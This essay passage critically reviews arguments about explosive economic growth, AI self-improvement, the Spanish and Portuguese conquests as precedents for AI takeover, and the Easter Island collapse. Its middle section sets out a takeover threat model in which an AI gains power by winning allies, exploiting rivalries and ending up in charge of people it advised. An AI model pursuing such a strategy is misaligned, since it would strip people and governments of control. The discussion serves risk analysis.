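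He believed beforehand in smooth acceleration, partly because it is the simpler theory. A model with three separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust than Roodman's, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also thought people take the three-rate model seriously mainly because of a popular belief that farming and industry were sudden revolutions, which is based on the same sort of guesswork that Garfinkel criticises. A model with one constant industrial growth rate fits the period with decent data, from 1500 onwards, very badly, because growth kept accelerating for centuries.

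Christiano is right about that model, but a single transition doesn't have to be sudden. Because countries industrialised at different times, world growth would have risen gradually even if each country changed its growth rate only once. If that explanation is right, growth should also stop accelerating once most of the world has industrialised. Smooth acceleration doesn't predict such a pause, and growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than Roodman's model predicts. Christiano acknowledges this slowdown as evidence against his view, though he notes that it is hard to reconcile with Hanson's model too.

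Roodman found a further difficulty when he tested his own model. He fitted it to the data before a given date, simulated the next few decades, and checked where the real economy fell among the results. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. It was also above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913, even though the model had by then been fitted to the earlier growth. This suggests that the nineteenth century broke with the previous trend. Stutz (2014), in *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*, argues for more continuity, and connects the modern population explosion with much older changes in politics and family life. Both could be right if those older changes made a later, sudden break possible.

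Garfinkel's archaeological evidence also has weaknesses. Some of it uses the number of radiocarbon-dated remains to track population, as Parkinson and colleagues did for Italy. Christiano doubts that this works when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind, as they did when they took up farming.

Roodman also replied to Garfinkel, pointing out that Garfinkel mainly tests whether *B* is 1, while the prospect of an explosion depends only on whether *B* is above 0. If *B* is 0.55, Kremer was wrong about the speed of the acceleration, but the curve still reaches infinity. This is a good answer to Garfinkel's tests of strict proportionality, but it doesn't deal with the poor data, because nobody can tell from a series of guesses whether *B* was 1, or even above 0, before 1500.

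He also objected that Garfinkel had no explicit statistical model. Any curve fits any data if we can attribute every difference to error. A proper test has to specify what the errors should look like, for example that they should not all fall on the same side of the curve for a century. Roodman's own test did this, which is how he found the problem with the nineteenth century. His standard is sound, but it detects only errors that produce a poor fit. McEvedy and Jones's guess for AD 1 could be badly wrong and still lie on the curve, because they chose it partly to fit.

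Roodman also defended the use of such simple models in general. Garfinkel had said he would be surprised if one variable and a few fixed numbers could describe ten thousand years of varied history. Roodman replied by citing the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people often forecast better when they take account of an outside view, a prediction based on the record of similar cases rather than the details of the case at hand. He added that Hanson's growth modes are also an outside view, so preferring outside views doesn't settle which of the two models to use.

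The outside view works best with many similar cases. Someone estimating how long a kitchen renovation will take can look up hundreds of earlier ones. There has been only one world economy, with at most two great accelerations. Roodman's data cover about 120 centuries but contain few independent cases, and the first two data points are five thousand years apart.

Roodman nevertheless thought it plausible that growth speeds up in jumps, and allowed that the jumps might all be in the past. He argued that jumps are no reassurance, because Hanson's model also predicts an explosion. If the next mode doubles the economy every few weeks, the one after it could arrive within days. But Hanson's forecast needs a series of jumps that follow a pattern. Apart from the growth of animal brains, which isn't an economy, he has two speed-ups, which is as little evidence as Manheim has for suggesting that AI's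 bad period will last a year. There is no pattern to continue if Garfinkel is right that the Industrial Revolution may have been a one-off.

Roodman also argued that giving his model even a little weight has a large effect on forecasts. Some of its futures contain infinite output, so combining it with an ordinary forecast makes average future output infinite. This is true but unpersuasive, since Roodman doesn't believe in the infinities himself. Someone who gives his model a 5 per cent chance of being right, and otherwise expects steady growth, should put the chance of an explosion at about 5 per cent. That may still be high enough to justify preparing for one.

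In *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers how his case would change if his account of the history is wrong. His best guess is that the data fit smooth acceleration reasonably well, though ambiguously. If they don't, the projection to 2047 fails. He would then fall back on Hanson's modes, though he admits there is no strong reason to expect them to follow any particular pattern. The theory that AI could cause explosive growth would lose some supporting evidence but would otherwise stand. Overall, he thinks his conclusions would still look about right, with somewhat weaker arguments.

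One of Karnofsky's uses of the history seems fair. He can use it to answer people who say that predictions of an economic explosion must meet a very high burden of proof because growth has always been steady. He needs only one example of growth speeding up, and the increase since 1500 is enough, whichever estimate of the Roman population is right. His argument is weaker when he says that a good replacement for Roodman's projection would probably still show a good chance of explosive growth this century. Garfinkel's one-off transition is also a candidate replacement, and it doesn't imply a good chance of explosive growth.

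### Could AI restart the acceleration?

Modern data suggest that growth may have accelerated for a long time and then stopped accelerating. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asks whether world output will grow by more than 30 per cent a year at some point before 2100. At that rate the economy would double in under three years. He notes that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, although growth in world output accelerated over the past ten thousand years.

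Davidson thinks one theory can explain both facts. In the past, extra output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Then, in one country after another, families that grew richer began to have fewer children (the demographic transition). Extra output no longer led to more people, so the feedback loop ended. AI that could do the work of researchers might restore it, because extra output could then pay for more computers to run the AI, which would produce more ideas. According to Karnofsky, most mainstream growth models imply explosive growth if machines fully automate both research and the production of goods.

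This argument is better than the extrapolation because it explains why growth accelerated, why the acceleration ended and what condition would bring it back. It also depends much less on estimates of ancient populations. Its weak point is the condition, since "fully automate" covers a lot of work that no machine can yet do. Davidson concludes in his report for Open Philanthropy that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also leaves open whether to give more weight to the long acceleration or the recent slowdown.

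For AI, the most important part of the loop is the improvement of AI itself, which researchers have begun to measure. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computers. They describe this with elasticities, where an elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1 per cent increase in one quantity raises another by 0.5 per cent.

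The efficiency of AI algorithms can be measured by how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. Better algorithms may make the next discovery easier or harder to find, and they also produce more capable AI, which can help to find it. Adding these two effects on the pace of improvement gives a total elasticity *E*. If *E* is above 1, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the yearly amount of improvement by more than 1 per cent, so progress accelerates by itself. This is the same condition as in the equation for world output, with *B* equal to *E* − 1.

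The history of technology gives some reason to expect an elasticity below 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from farming to computer chips, discoveries have become harder to make as the easy ones ran out, and companies have kept up steady progress only by putting more and more effort into research. Better AI would have to contribute enough to research to outweigh this growing difficulty.

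They measure AI ability with an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each one-point rise in the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They estimate from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work that the figure has been about 9 per cent since companies introduced coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit software with little supervision. They say there is ample evidence that this figure has been rising.

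At 9 per cent, the loop has roughly six-tenths of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Each improvement in algorithms would lead to another about 0.6 times as large, then to one about 0.36 times as large as the original, and so on, for a total approaching 2.5 times the original improvement. The loop could therefore still make algorithms improve two and a half times as fast as outside effort alone would. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model to make a similar distinction between rapid progress and self-amplification. Progress can be rapid without self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before anyone notices faster progress. Improvements shared between companies could also make AI research as a whole self-amplifying when no single company's research is.

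The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues call their estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation and describe the uncertainty in both the data and the model as vast. For instance, AI companies publish nothing on how much computing they use to run AI researchers. The estimate could improve if a company released better figures, whereas no one can now count the people who were alive in AD 1.

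Even if AI progress passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing needed from 100 units to 55. Making it infinitely efficient cuts the total to 50, so overall efficiency can't more than double unless the other process improves too. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary speed-up a growth spurt. Shortages of computing power, data or human judgement could also end one. A smooth curve through world history leaves out such limits.

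### Rapid progress without rapid growth

So far, faster AI progress and faster economic growth have gone together. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a case where AI research could accelerate without accelerating the economy. AI might become extremely good at tasks whose answers are easy to check, including improving algorithms and much of mathematics and programming, but remain mediocre at most other paid work.

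This possibility weakens the original argument's link between economic growth and danger. Existential risk depends on how quickly particular dangerous abilities arrive, and total output is a poor measure of that. An AI that was superb at programming might be very good at breaking into computer systems even if restaurants and building sites carried on as before, so world output would show little sign of the danger. An economy could also grow very fast by producing more houses and clothes without bringing anyone closer to a weapon that could end humanity.

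If growth did explode, the worry about having too little time would be reasonable. Governments took about thirteen years to get from the first scientific warnings about the ozone layer to the Montreal Protocol of 1987. In thirteen years, an economy growing by 3 per cent a year expands by about half, while one growing by 30 per cent a year becomes about thirty times as large. Faster research would also speed up work on vaccines, safer software and other defences against new dangers. But governments would still have to negotiate treaties and legislatures would still have to vote on them, and economic growth would not by itself make either faster.

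Governments could also slow the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect that politics and regulation could considerably delay the use of new AI even if the feedback loop became strong enough. Roodman's and Hanson's equations don't account for such decisions, since both predict future growth from past growth alone.

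## The Spanish and Portuguese conquests as precedents for an AI takeover

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that an AI system could take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. He points out that a few small European forces overcame far larger societies in the early sixteenth century without being nearly that strong. He is answering people who infer that an AI would need such an advantage because, however fast AI improves, a single system would start with hardly any money and no army. Kokotajlo wrote the essay for AI Impacts and later led the writing of *AI 2027*.

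1. Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque each gained control of a huge region within a few years, using roughly a thousand European soldiers or fewer.
2. Their technology and strategy were better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly better.
3. A small force with a moderate advantage can therefore sometimes take over a much larger society.
4. An AI with a moderate advantage over people might do the same.

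Kokotajlo thinks this history makes a takeover by a small AI less implausible than people sometimes suppose, though he doesn't claim that it proves anything about AI.

### Three small forces

Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. In Kokotajlo's telling, Cortés gathered allies who resented Aztec rule, entered the city as a guest, took the emperor Montezuma hostage and ruled through him. In the summer of 1520 its people drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, and won.

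Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, as a civil war was ending. He invited the victorious emperor, Atahualpa, to a meeting, ambushed his attendants and took him hostage. For months Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa, then killed him and installed a puppet, Manco Inca. Manco later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the capital.

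Afonso, a Portuguese commander, set out in 1506 to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo doubts that equipment alone explains these victories. He doesn't think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his weapons, trained them and gone home. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practised. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century. He suggests that an AI's intelligence might make up for its lack of such experience, but that is a large assumption. Pizarro could copy what had worked for Cortés, but an AI would have no such example to follow because no AI has yet taken over a country.

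Kokotajlo adds that if the conquistadors had no special cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, because they won with fewer advantages. That follows only if nothing else explains their victories, and his critics offer several other explanations.

### Did disease do most of the work?

One reader of the essay argued that epidemics destroyed the American empires and that Spanish skill mattered little. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war. In Peru, an epidemic killed the previous Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which led to the civil war. If disease was the main cause, the reader said, people worried about AI should study whether AI could create a pandemic rather than how Cortés negotiated.

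Kokotajlo replied that smallpox came to Mexico only after Cortés had won allies and entered Tenochtitlan, and that it killed his allies too. He also argued that even if 90 per cent of the population had died, the odds against the Spaniards would still have been 1,000 to one, down from 10,000 to one. The reader answered that a society in which nine people out of ten have died can't organise a defence, so its strength falls by much more than its population. Kokotajlo thought the toll at that stage was closer to half. The Black Death killed on a similar scale in Europe, and he doubted that small bands of outsiders had taken over governments there. But many of the Spaniards in Mexico were immune to smallpox because they had survived it as children, and nobody in Europe had a similar advantage.

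Kokotajlo's main reply is that Afonso succeeded without any help from disease. This is true, but Afonso captured ports, not empires, and his opponents had weapons similar to his own. Cortés and Pizarro, who took over whole empires, were helped by both an epidemic and weapons their opponents didn't know.

In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist Jason Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over Asian and African states before the Industrial Revolution. In his account, the Portuguese, including Afonso, did well at sea because the great land empires of Asia cared little about it, and on land they usually had to defer to local rulers. Kokotajlo also overstates Afonso's achievement when he says the plan was complete by 1513. That year Afonso failed to capture Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, and merchants could still send spices to the Mediterranean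 by that route.

Another reader suggested a case that suits Kokotajlo's argument better. In 1757 Robert Clive of the East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against about 50,000. Much of the larger army stood aside because its commander had made a deal with Clive. Eight years later the Company, a private business, had the right to collect taxes from tens of millions of people. The Company won without an epidemic, but it had traded in India for nearly a century and a half, so it knew the country far better than Cortés knew Mexico.

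Kokotajlo was persuaded enough to add a caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew it after reading more history. Recent scholarship partly supports him. Dyck's *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024) reviews eight books on the conquests and finds that historians have moved away from explanations based on disease, but also from those based on technology. Kokotajlo therefore can't cite these historians against the disease theory without also weakening his own.

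### Who did the fighting?

Dyck writes that scholars have asked for centuries how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. Kokotajlo asks the same question, which Dyck calls misleading. Historians now ask why so many different groups, most of them indigenous, joined these wars. The best-known of these historians is Matthew Restall, who argued in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that the conquistadors included Black Africans and a much larger number of indigenous people.

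In *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Restall estimates that Spaniards made up about one in 200 of the force that attacked Tenochtitlan, and that the attackers outnumbered the Aztec army by five to one. Kokotajlo puts the Aztec army at between 80,000 and 300,000, which would make it roughly as large as the attacking force, or larger. If Restall is right, the attackers' victory is not surprising.

Restall also finds that between 2,600 and 3,000 Spaniards landed in Mexico during the war and that about two-thirds of them died, more than three times the number who first arrived with Cortés. These figures are hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's claim that the conquests were more or less completed without support from home, although many of the later arrivals came from Spain's Caribbean colonies.

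Kokotajlo accepts that local people did most of the fighting. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk he gave in June 2020, he describes a military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror wins a small battle, gains allies and uses them in the next one. After the talk he said that local people made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army. On this view, the Spaniards won by recruiting allies, so their reliance on them is no objection to the analogy.

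But it is unclear who was using whom. Tlaxcala, a city-state the Aztecs had never conquered, had its own reasons to destroy Tenochtitlan, and in Restall's account the Spaniards were one small unit in its army. Dyck reports that Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often started these alliances. Kokotajlo wonders why no ambitious local ruler allied with some of the quarrelling Spaniards and prevailed. Several rulers did use the Spaniards against their enemies, and for a while some of their people lived better as a result, but that doesn't explain why the Spaniards ended up ruling these allies too.

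### How much did the Spaniards control, and when?

As The New York Review of Books summarises him, Restall argues that the Spaniards took over slowly. In 1521 they had too little money and too few men to govern what they had won, so local nobles went on running their own cities. Aztec nobles were still governing Mexico City in 1620, under a Spanish viceroy. Meanwhile, epidemics and forced labour reduced the population by about 90 per cent in eighty years. Settlers from Spain and enslaved people from Africa and the Caribbean replaced those who died, and the nobles gradually lost their importance.

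Other regions held out longer. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel Maya fought beside the Spaniards and then rose against them twice. The Spaniards captured the last Inca stronghold in 1572 and the last independent Maya kingdom in 1697.

When a critic made this point, Kokotajlo replied that the important date for the people being conquered is when they lose their last realistic chance to expel the invaders, not when the invaders gain full control. That holds even if the worst consequences come decades later. This is a good reply, and it would apply equally to AI, since people could lose the ability to reverse a takeover long before they noticed its full effects.

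It is hard to say when the conquests became irreversible. Manco Inca's rebellion began in 1536, more than three years after Pizarro captured Atahualpa, and it nearly succeeded. In Mexico, the loss of nine-tenths of the population may have been what made Spanish rule irreversible. Kokotajlo suggests that disease may have enabled the Spaniards to turn on their allies after Tenochtitlan fell. Disease may therefore have mattered less to the quick early victories than to making Spanish rule last. Those victories left local rulers with a great deal of power, and Kokotajlo's argument depends on a conquest that was both quick and lasting.

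### Kokotajlo's predictions

Kokotajlo wrote the essay after reading Wikipedia articles and warned readers that he was not a historian. He then decided to read William Prescott's 1840s histories of the conquests of Mexico and Peru. Before getting far, he posted predictions of what he would conclude, each with a credence (how likely he thought it was), and later posted the results. The table shows six of the predictions.

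| Prediction | Credence | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Disease killed at least a tenth as many of Cortés's allies as of his enemies, and at most ten times as many | 80% | Right, though Prescott gives no numbers |
| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease | 80% | Right |
| Some evidence would show disease helping the Spaniards to keep control | 60% | Between unclear and wrong |
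| The Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Steel armour mattered most to Cortés, then horses, steel weapons and guns | 20% | Wrong; he ranked horses first and thought ships might belong near the top |
| Pizarro based his strategy on Cortés's experience | 90% | Right |

He counted the prediction about Cortés's chances as right partly because Cortés had ruled all Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived. Restall denies this. According to The New York Review of Books, Restall thinks Montezuma went on governing until war was about to break out, and that the escorts who followed the Spaniards around the city were guarding them. Restall also points out that nothing the Spaniards wrote during their 235 days there has survived, although Cortés had worked as a notary and had good legal reasons to keep records.

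The reviewer thinks Restall goes too far. Several witnesses, including some testifying against Cortés, said Montezuma had accepted some kind of submission to the Spanish king. But a speech of submission doesn't show that Cortés was running the country. If he wasn't running it, Kokotajlo loses his best evidence that the Spaniards could have won without disease, though they might have won anyway.

Kokotajlo may have graded himself too harshly on his prediction that disease helped the Spaniards keep control. He found little sign of this in Prescott, but it is central to Restall's explanation. If he had marked the prediction correct, it would have counted against his main argument.

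In his talk, Kokotajlo mentioned that many Spaniards gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Dyck notes that the Incas captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. These examples support Kokotajlo's view that the Spaniards' technological advantage was limited, and also suggest that such an advantage shrinks once opponents have had time to study it.

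Prescott was a poor choice for this test. Dyck blames him for much of the popular picture of brave, technologically advanced Europeans defeating people who had no chance. Wikipedia articles may reflect the same tradition, so Prescott's agreement with them is weak evidence that they are right. When a reader recommended Restall, Kokotajlo replied that the newer books seemed more tendentious than Prescott. He later wrote that he had read three books by historians and that his essay had held up very well.

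Another reader praised the predictions but thought the criteria for judging them were vague. One prediction was that the Incas would make "at least three serious mistakes", and only Kokotajlo could decide what counted as serious. Still, he stated in advance what he expected to find, which few people who argue from history do, and he reported the predictions that failed.

### What the conquests prove

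The conquest of Mexico is a counterexample to the claim that a would-be ruler needs more power than everyone else combined. In 1519 the Spaniards had a tiny share of the military power in Mexico, yet they and their successors ended up ruling it. This part of the argument doesn't depend on disputes over how many people smallpox killed, who recruited whom, or how long the conquest took.

The disputes affect what the case is an example of. Kokotajlo wants an example of a small force that takes over quickly because it is moderately better at fighting and diplomacy. In the history that specialists now defend, a small group of newcomers joined one side in a local war, received steady reinforcements, and gained lasting control over several decades while most of the population died. An AI might do something similar, but it would need more than a moderate advantage in skill.

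Cortés also conquered only one region, and ships kept bringing him soldiers, horses and weapons from places the Aztecs could not reach. An AI trying to control the whole world would have no outside base to supply it. It might be able to make copies of itself instead, but the history of Mexico can't show whether that would be enough.

### The expeditions that failed

One could object that Kokotajlo picked three winners. He answers that luck or genius might explain one great conqueror, but hardly three from the same small part of Europe within thirty years. He also says that he predicted a third before he had heard of Afonso. But he was looking for another successful conqueror, so his search was unlikely to turn up a failure. And since Pizarro learned from Cortés, their victories are not independent.

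He also claims that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success. Asked about failures after the talk, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar.

Failures are easy to overlook because historians write less about them. Dyck says most histories of the conquest of Peru mention Pedro de Alvarado's expedition to Ecuador only in passing. Histories of Latin America often ignore the colony in Venezuela that the Welsers, a German banking family, governed from 1528 to 1556 and then lost.

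These are eight of the better-known Spanish expeditions. Most of the numbers are approximate.

| Leader and target | Began | Spaniards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, Mexico | 1519 | 500 | Conquest, with later reinforcements |
| Ponce de León, Florida | 1521 | 200 | The Calusa drove them off and fatally wounded him |
| Montejo, Yucatán | 1527 | 400 | Withdrew, tried again and had left by 1535 |
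| Narváez, Florida | 1528 | 300 | Four reached Mexico City eight years later |
| Pizarro, Peru | 1532 | 168 | Conquest, with later reinforcements |
| Alvarado, Ecuador | 1534 | 500 | Lost many people in the snow and found a rival Spaniard already there |
| Jiménez de Quesada, Colombia | 1536 | 800 | Fewer than 200 reached the highlands, but they conquered the Muisca |
| Soto, south-eastern North America | 1539 | 600 | About half survived; he died and they founded no colony |

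Three of the eight attacks succeeded. The formula used earlier for technological revolutions gives an expected success rate of (3 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.14 to 0.70. If we count only the attacks on the Aztec and Inca empires, both succeeded and the expected rate is 0.75. This list isn't a proper sample, and some of the results are debatable. Alvarado failed because another Spaniard got to Ecuador first, so its people were conquered anyway. Montejo also counts as a failure, but his son conquered much of Yucatán in the 1540s.

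The Portuguese sometimes failed too. Besides Afonso's defeat at Aden, Chinese fleets beat them in 1521 and 1522, and an expedition into south-eastern Africa in the 1570s lost most of its men to disease and achieved little.

Kokotajlo could fairly reply that Narváez and Soto found no empire to seize. But that means an expedition's success depended heavily on the kind of society it attacked. Pizarro could paralyse the Inca state by capturing one man. The Maya had many rulers, and the Spaniards took more than 150 years to defeat them all. Today's world has nearly 200 states and no single ruler whose capture would paralyse it, so in that respect it is more like the Maya. But like Mexico at the time of the conquest, it also has many rivalries for an outsider to exploit.

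### AI systems as allies

Because the conquerors relied on local allies, the conquests are a better precedent for people losing power to AIs that helped them defeat other people than for a small AI defeating a united humanity. Kokotajlo describes a conflict in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up in charge. Tlaxcala's leaders similarly got the victory they wanted over the Aztecs, but later became subjects of the Spanish who had helped them.

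A government might similarly give AI systems control of its weapons or its economy to beat a rival, and then be unable to take it back. The comparison works only if the AI systems have aims of their own, as the Spaniards did. If they do, the danger depends on how badly people want to defeat one another as well as on what the AI can do. Agreements between rivals could then reduce the risk even if nobody found a way to make the AI safer. Modern governments can read about what happened to Tlaxcala, whereas the Tlaxcalans had little way of knowing what Spaniards had done in the Caribbean. Governments may still accept an AI's help, though, if they think a rival is about to.

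## Past collapses as warnings for a global civilisation

The Aztec and Inca empires fell after outsiders arrived, so people who warn that a civilisation can ruin itself have most often cited Easter Island instead. The island, also called Rapa Nui, is in the Pacific, more than 1,900 kilometres from the nearest inhabited island. Polynesian sailors had settled it by about 1250, and their descendants, the Rapanui, carved hundreds of giant stone statues. Europeans first came in 1722 and found very few trees. Visitors that century estimated the population at 1,500 to 3,000.

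### Diamond's story and the planet

Diamond (1995), in *Easter's End*, blamed the Easter Islanders for their society's collapse. In his account, they cut down the whole palm forest for farmland, fuel and timber. Without trees, they could no longer build seagoing canoes, and the soil washed away. The population, which may have reached 15,000, starved and fought until the society collapsed, probably in the 1600s. His bestseller *Collapse* (2005) repeated the story. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Collapse of Collapse* quotes his description of the island as "the clearest example of a society that destroyed itself by overexploiting its own resources".

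Diamond wrote in *The Lessons of Easter Island*, a copy of the 1995 essay, that "Easter Island is Earth writ small". Like the islanders, he argued, we have a growing population, shrinking resources and nowhere else to go. He also explained how people could let their forest disappear. It shrank so slowly that only the old would have noticed, and chiefs and carvers whose positions depended on felling trees would have overruled anyone who objected.

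In 2018 the astrophysicist Adam Frank and his colleagues extended the idea to any technological civilisation on any planet. *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"* (2021), a follow-up, describes their model as a set of simple equations for a population that changes its planet by consuming resources. Using more energy lets the population grow but also alters the climate, which can reduce the number of people the planet supports. Depending on the numbers chosen, the population levels off, dies back to a fraction of its peak or disappears. According to the University of Rochester, where Frank works, the team based the model partly on Easter Island.

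### Dates, gardens and genomes

Everyone in this debate agrees that Easter Island lost its forest. Rats that came with the settlers probably did some of the damage by eating palm seeds. The dispute is about whether the population crashed before Europeans arrived in 1722.

In 2013 the archaeologist Mara Mulrooney analysed 313 radiocarbon dates from across the island. If society had collapsed in the 1600s, there should be far fewer traces of settlement and farming from the following decades. But she found that people went on using the land until after Europeans arrived. In her earlier thesis, *Continuity or Collapse?*, she had argued that no study offered enough evidence for or against a collapse. Her dates count strongly against people abandoning most of the island, but less strongly against a fall in numbers, because half as many people could have gone on using the same fields. Radiocarbon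 dating for this period is also often too imprecise to distinguish charcoal from 1680 from charcoal from 1750. The University of Oregon's *Research upends the timing of Easter Island's societal collapse* reports a similar result for the statue platforms, which people kept building and using for at least 150 years after 1600.

Researchers have also estimated how many people the island could have fed. The Rapanui grew sweet potatoes in rock gardens, where stones sheltered the plants, kept the soil moist and added minerals. In *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024) trained a computer program on gardens already identified by ground surveys, then used it to search satellite images for gardens. The images were taken in short-wave infrared, which shows differences in moisture and minerals. The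 program classified land correctly 82 per cent of the time. After removing obvious mistakes by hand, the team found 0.76 square kilometres of gardens, whereas an earlier satellite survey had found between 4.9 and 21.1.

The team calculated how many people the gardens could feed under six combinations of soil quality and fallow period, and the average was about 2,000. They then added half as many again for seafood and other crops, bringing the total to about 3,000, in line with what early visitors reported.

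This calculation appears to contain a tenfold error. A square kilometre is 100 hectares, so 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares, but the paper's population estimates use 760.

| People supported | With 760 hectares, as published | With 76 hectares |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the six estimates | 716 | 72 |
| Average | 2,000 | 200 |
| Highest | 3,901 | 390 |
| Average plus half for other food | 3,000 | 300 |

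If the gardens covered 76 hectares, they fed a few hundred people at most, and the islanders must have got most of their food elsewhere. We could then infer little about the population from the area of the gardens. If they covered 760 hectares (7.6 square kilometres), their area is within the range of the earlier survey that the paper set out to correct. Neither figure shows that the island could support only 3,000 people. Even with the published numbers, increasing the highest estimate by half, instead of the average, gives about 5,850 people.

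Other archaeologists raised different objections, which Bower (2024) reported in the Science News article *A new study challenges the idea that Rapa Nui islanders caused an 'ecocide'*. Christopher Stevenson, who worked on the earlier survey, said the program missed known gardens on the slopes of the largest volcano because it had been trained only on gardens near the coast. Sarah Sherwood and Jo Anne Van Tilburg had found signs of crops at an inland statue quarry, in soil so fertile that it needed no rock gardens. They added that nobody knows which gardens were in use at the same time.

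The genetic evidence is much better. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced DNA from the remains of 15 Rapanui in a Paris museum, probably all born before the disasters of the 1860s. When a population shrinks to a few people, their descendants share more stretches of DNA, and the pattern of shared stretches gives a rough date for when the population was smallest. The 15 genomes suggest that this was about 800 years before these people were born, which the team connects with the settlement of the island, and that the population grew steadily afterwards.

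The team then simulated histories in which the population fell a second time. Simulations in which half or fewer of the people survived did not match the real DNA. A fall from 15,000 to the numbers that early visitors reported would have left only 10 to 20 per cent alive, so the result is strong evidence against Diamond's story. It doesn't exclude a smaller loss, such as a fall from 4,000 people to 3,000, in which three-quarters would have survived.

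The title of the University of Copenhagen's 2024 press release, *Easter Island population collapse never happened*, is therefore stronger than the data justify. In the release, Moreno-Mayar says that in his personal opinion the idea of ecological suicide belongs to a "colonial narrative" about people too primitive to manage their resources. That may help explain why the story was popular, but it doesn't show whether the story was true.

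### What is left of the collapse

In 2011 Diamond defended his account against Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, who blamed rats for much of the deforestation and Europeans for the fall in population. RealKM's *Collapse of the Easter Island ecocide theory* quotes his claim that "essentially all other archaeologists" with active programmes on the island considered Hunt and Lipo's conclusions transparently wrong. He also gave detailed reasons, but his appeal to expert opinion is weaker now than it was then.

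A later defence drops the part of the story that made it famous. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020), in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, used 244 radiocarbon dates, 218 of them from Mulrooney's collection, to track the population, as researchers had done for prehistoric Italy. They found that the population fell between about 1430 and 1550 and again between about 1640 and 1700. To explain this, they used a standard equation for population growth,

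*N*<sub>t</sub> = *N*<sub>t−1</sub> × *e*<sup>*r*(1 − *N*<sub>t−1</sub>/*K*)</sup>,

where *N* is the population, *t* counts steps of 30 years, *r* is the fastest possible growth rate and *K* is the number of people the island can support. The population grows while it is below *K* and shrinks if *K* drops below it. With a constant *K*, the model accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in the data. When *K* could change with either palm cover or climate, that rose to about 90 per cent.

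Lima and colleagues conclude that a long drying trend made the land less productive, that people cleared the forest because they needed more farmland, and that deforestation did not itself cause the collapse. But it is hard to separate the two explanations using their figures, because palm cover and rainfall declined over the same centuries and fit the population about equally well. The model is also fitted to only about twenty time steps, and other things that changed steadily over the period might have fit too.

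*Variation in Rapa Nui (Easter Island) land use*, which dates obsidian tools by the water their surfaces have absorbed, also reports that farming and population peaked before Europeans arrived. In 2021, *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* applied a different statistical method to similar records and reached the opposite conclusion from Lima's team. A moderate decline before 1722 is still possible, but if drought caused it, the islanders did not destroy themselves.

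The best-documented collapse came later, in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped about a third of the islanders and returned only a few. Smallpox followed, and the population fell to about 110. *The Enigmas of Rapa Nui* calls this the real collapse of Rapanui culture, but leaves open whether the population had also fallen earlier.

### Which warnings needed a collapse?

Diamond's story combines the claim that a society destroyed itself with the claim that people can use up something they depend on. The loss of the forest still supports the second claim, which is enough for many environmental warnings. Someone can warn that farmers will pump an aquifer dry without citing a case in which everybody starved. There are also better-documented examples, such as the cod off Newfoundland, which became so scarce that Canada closed the fishery in 1992.

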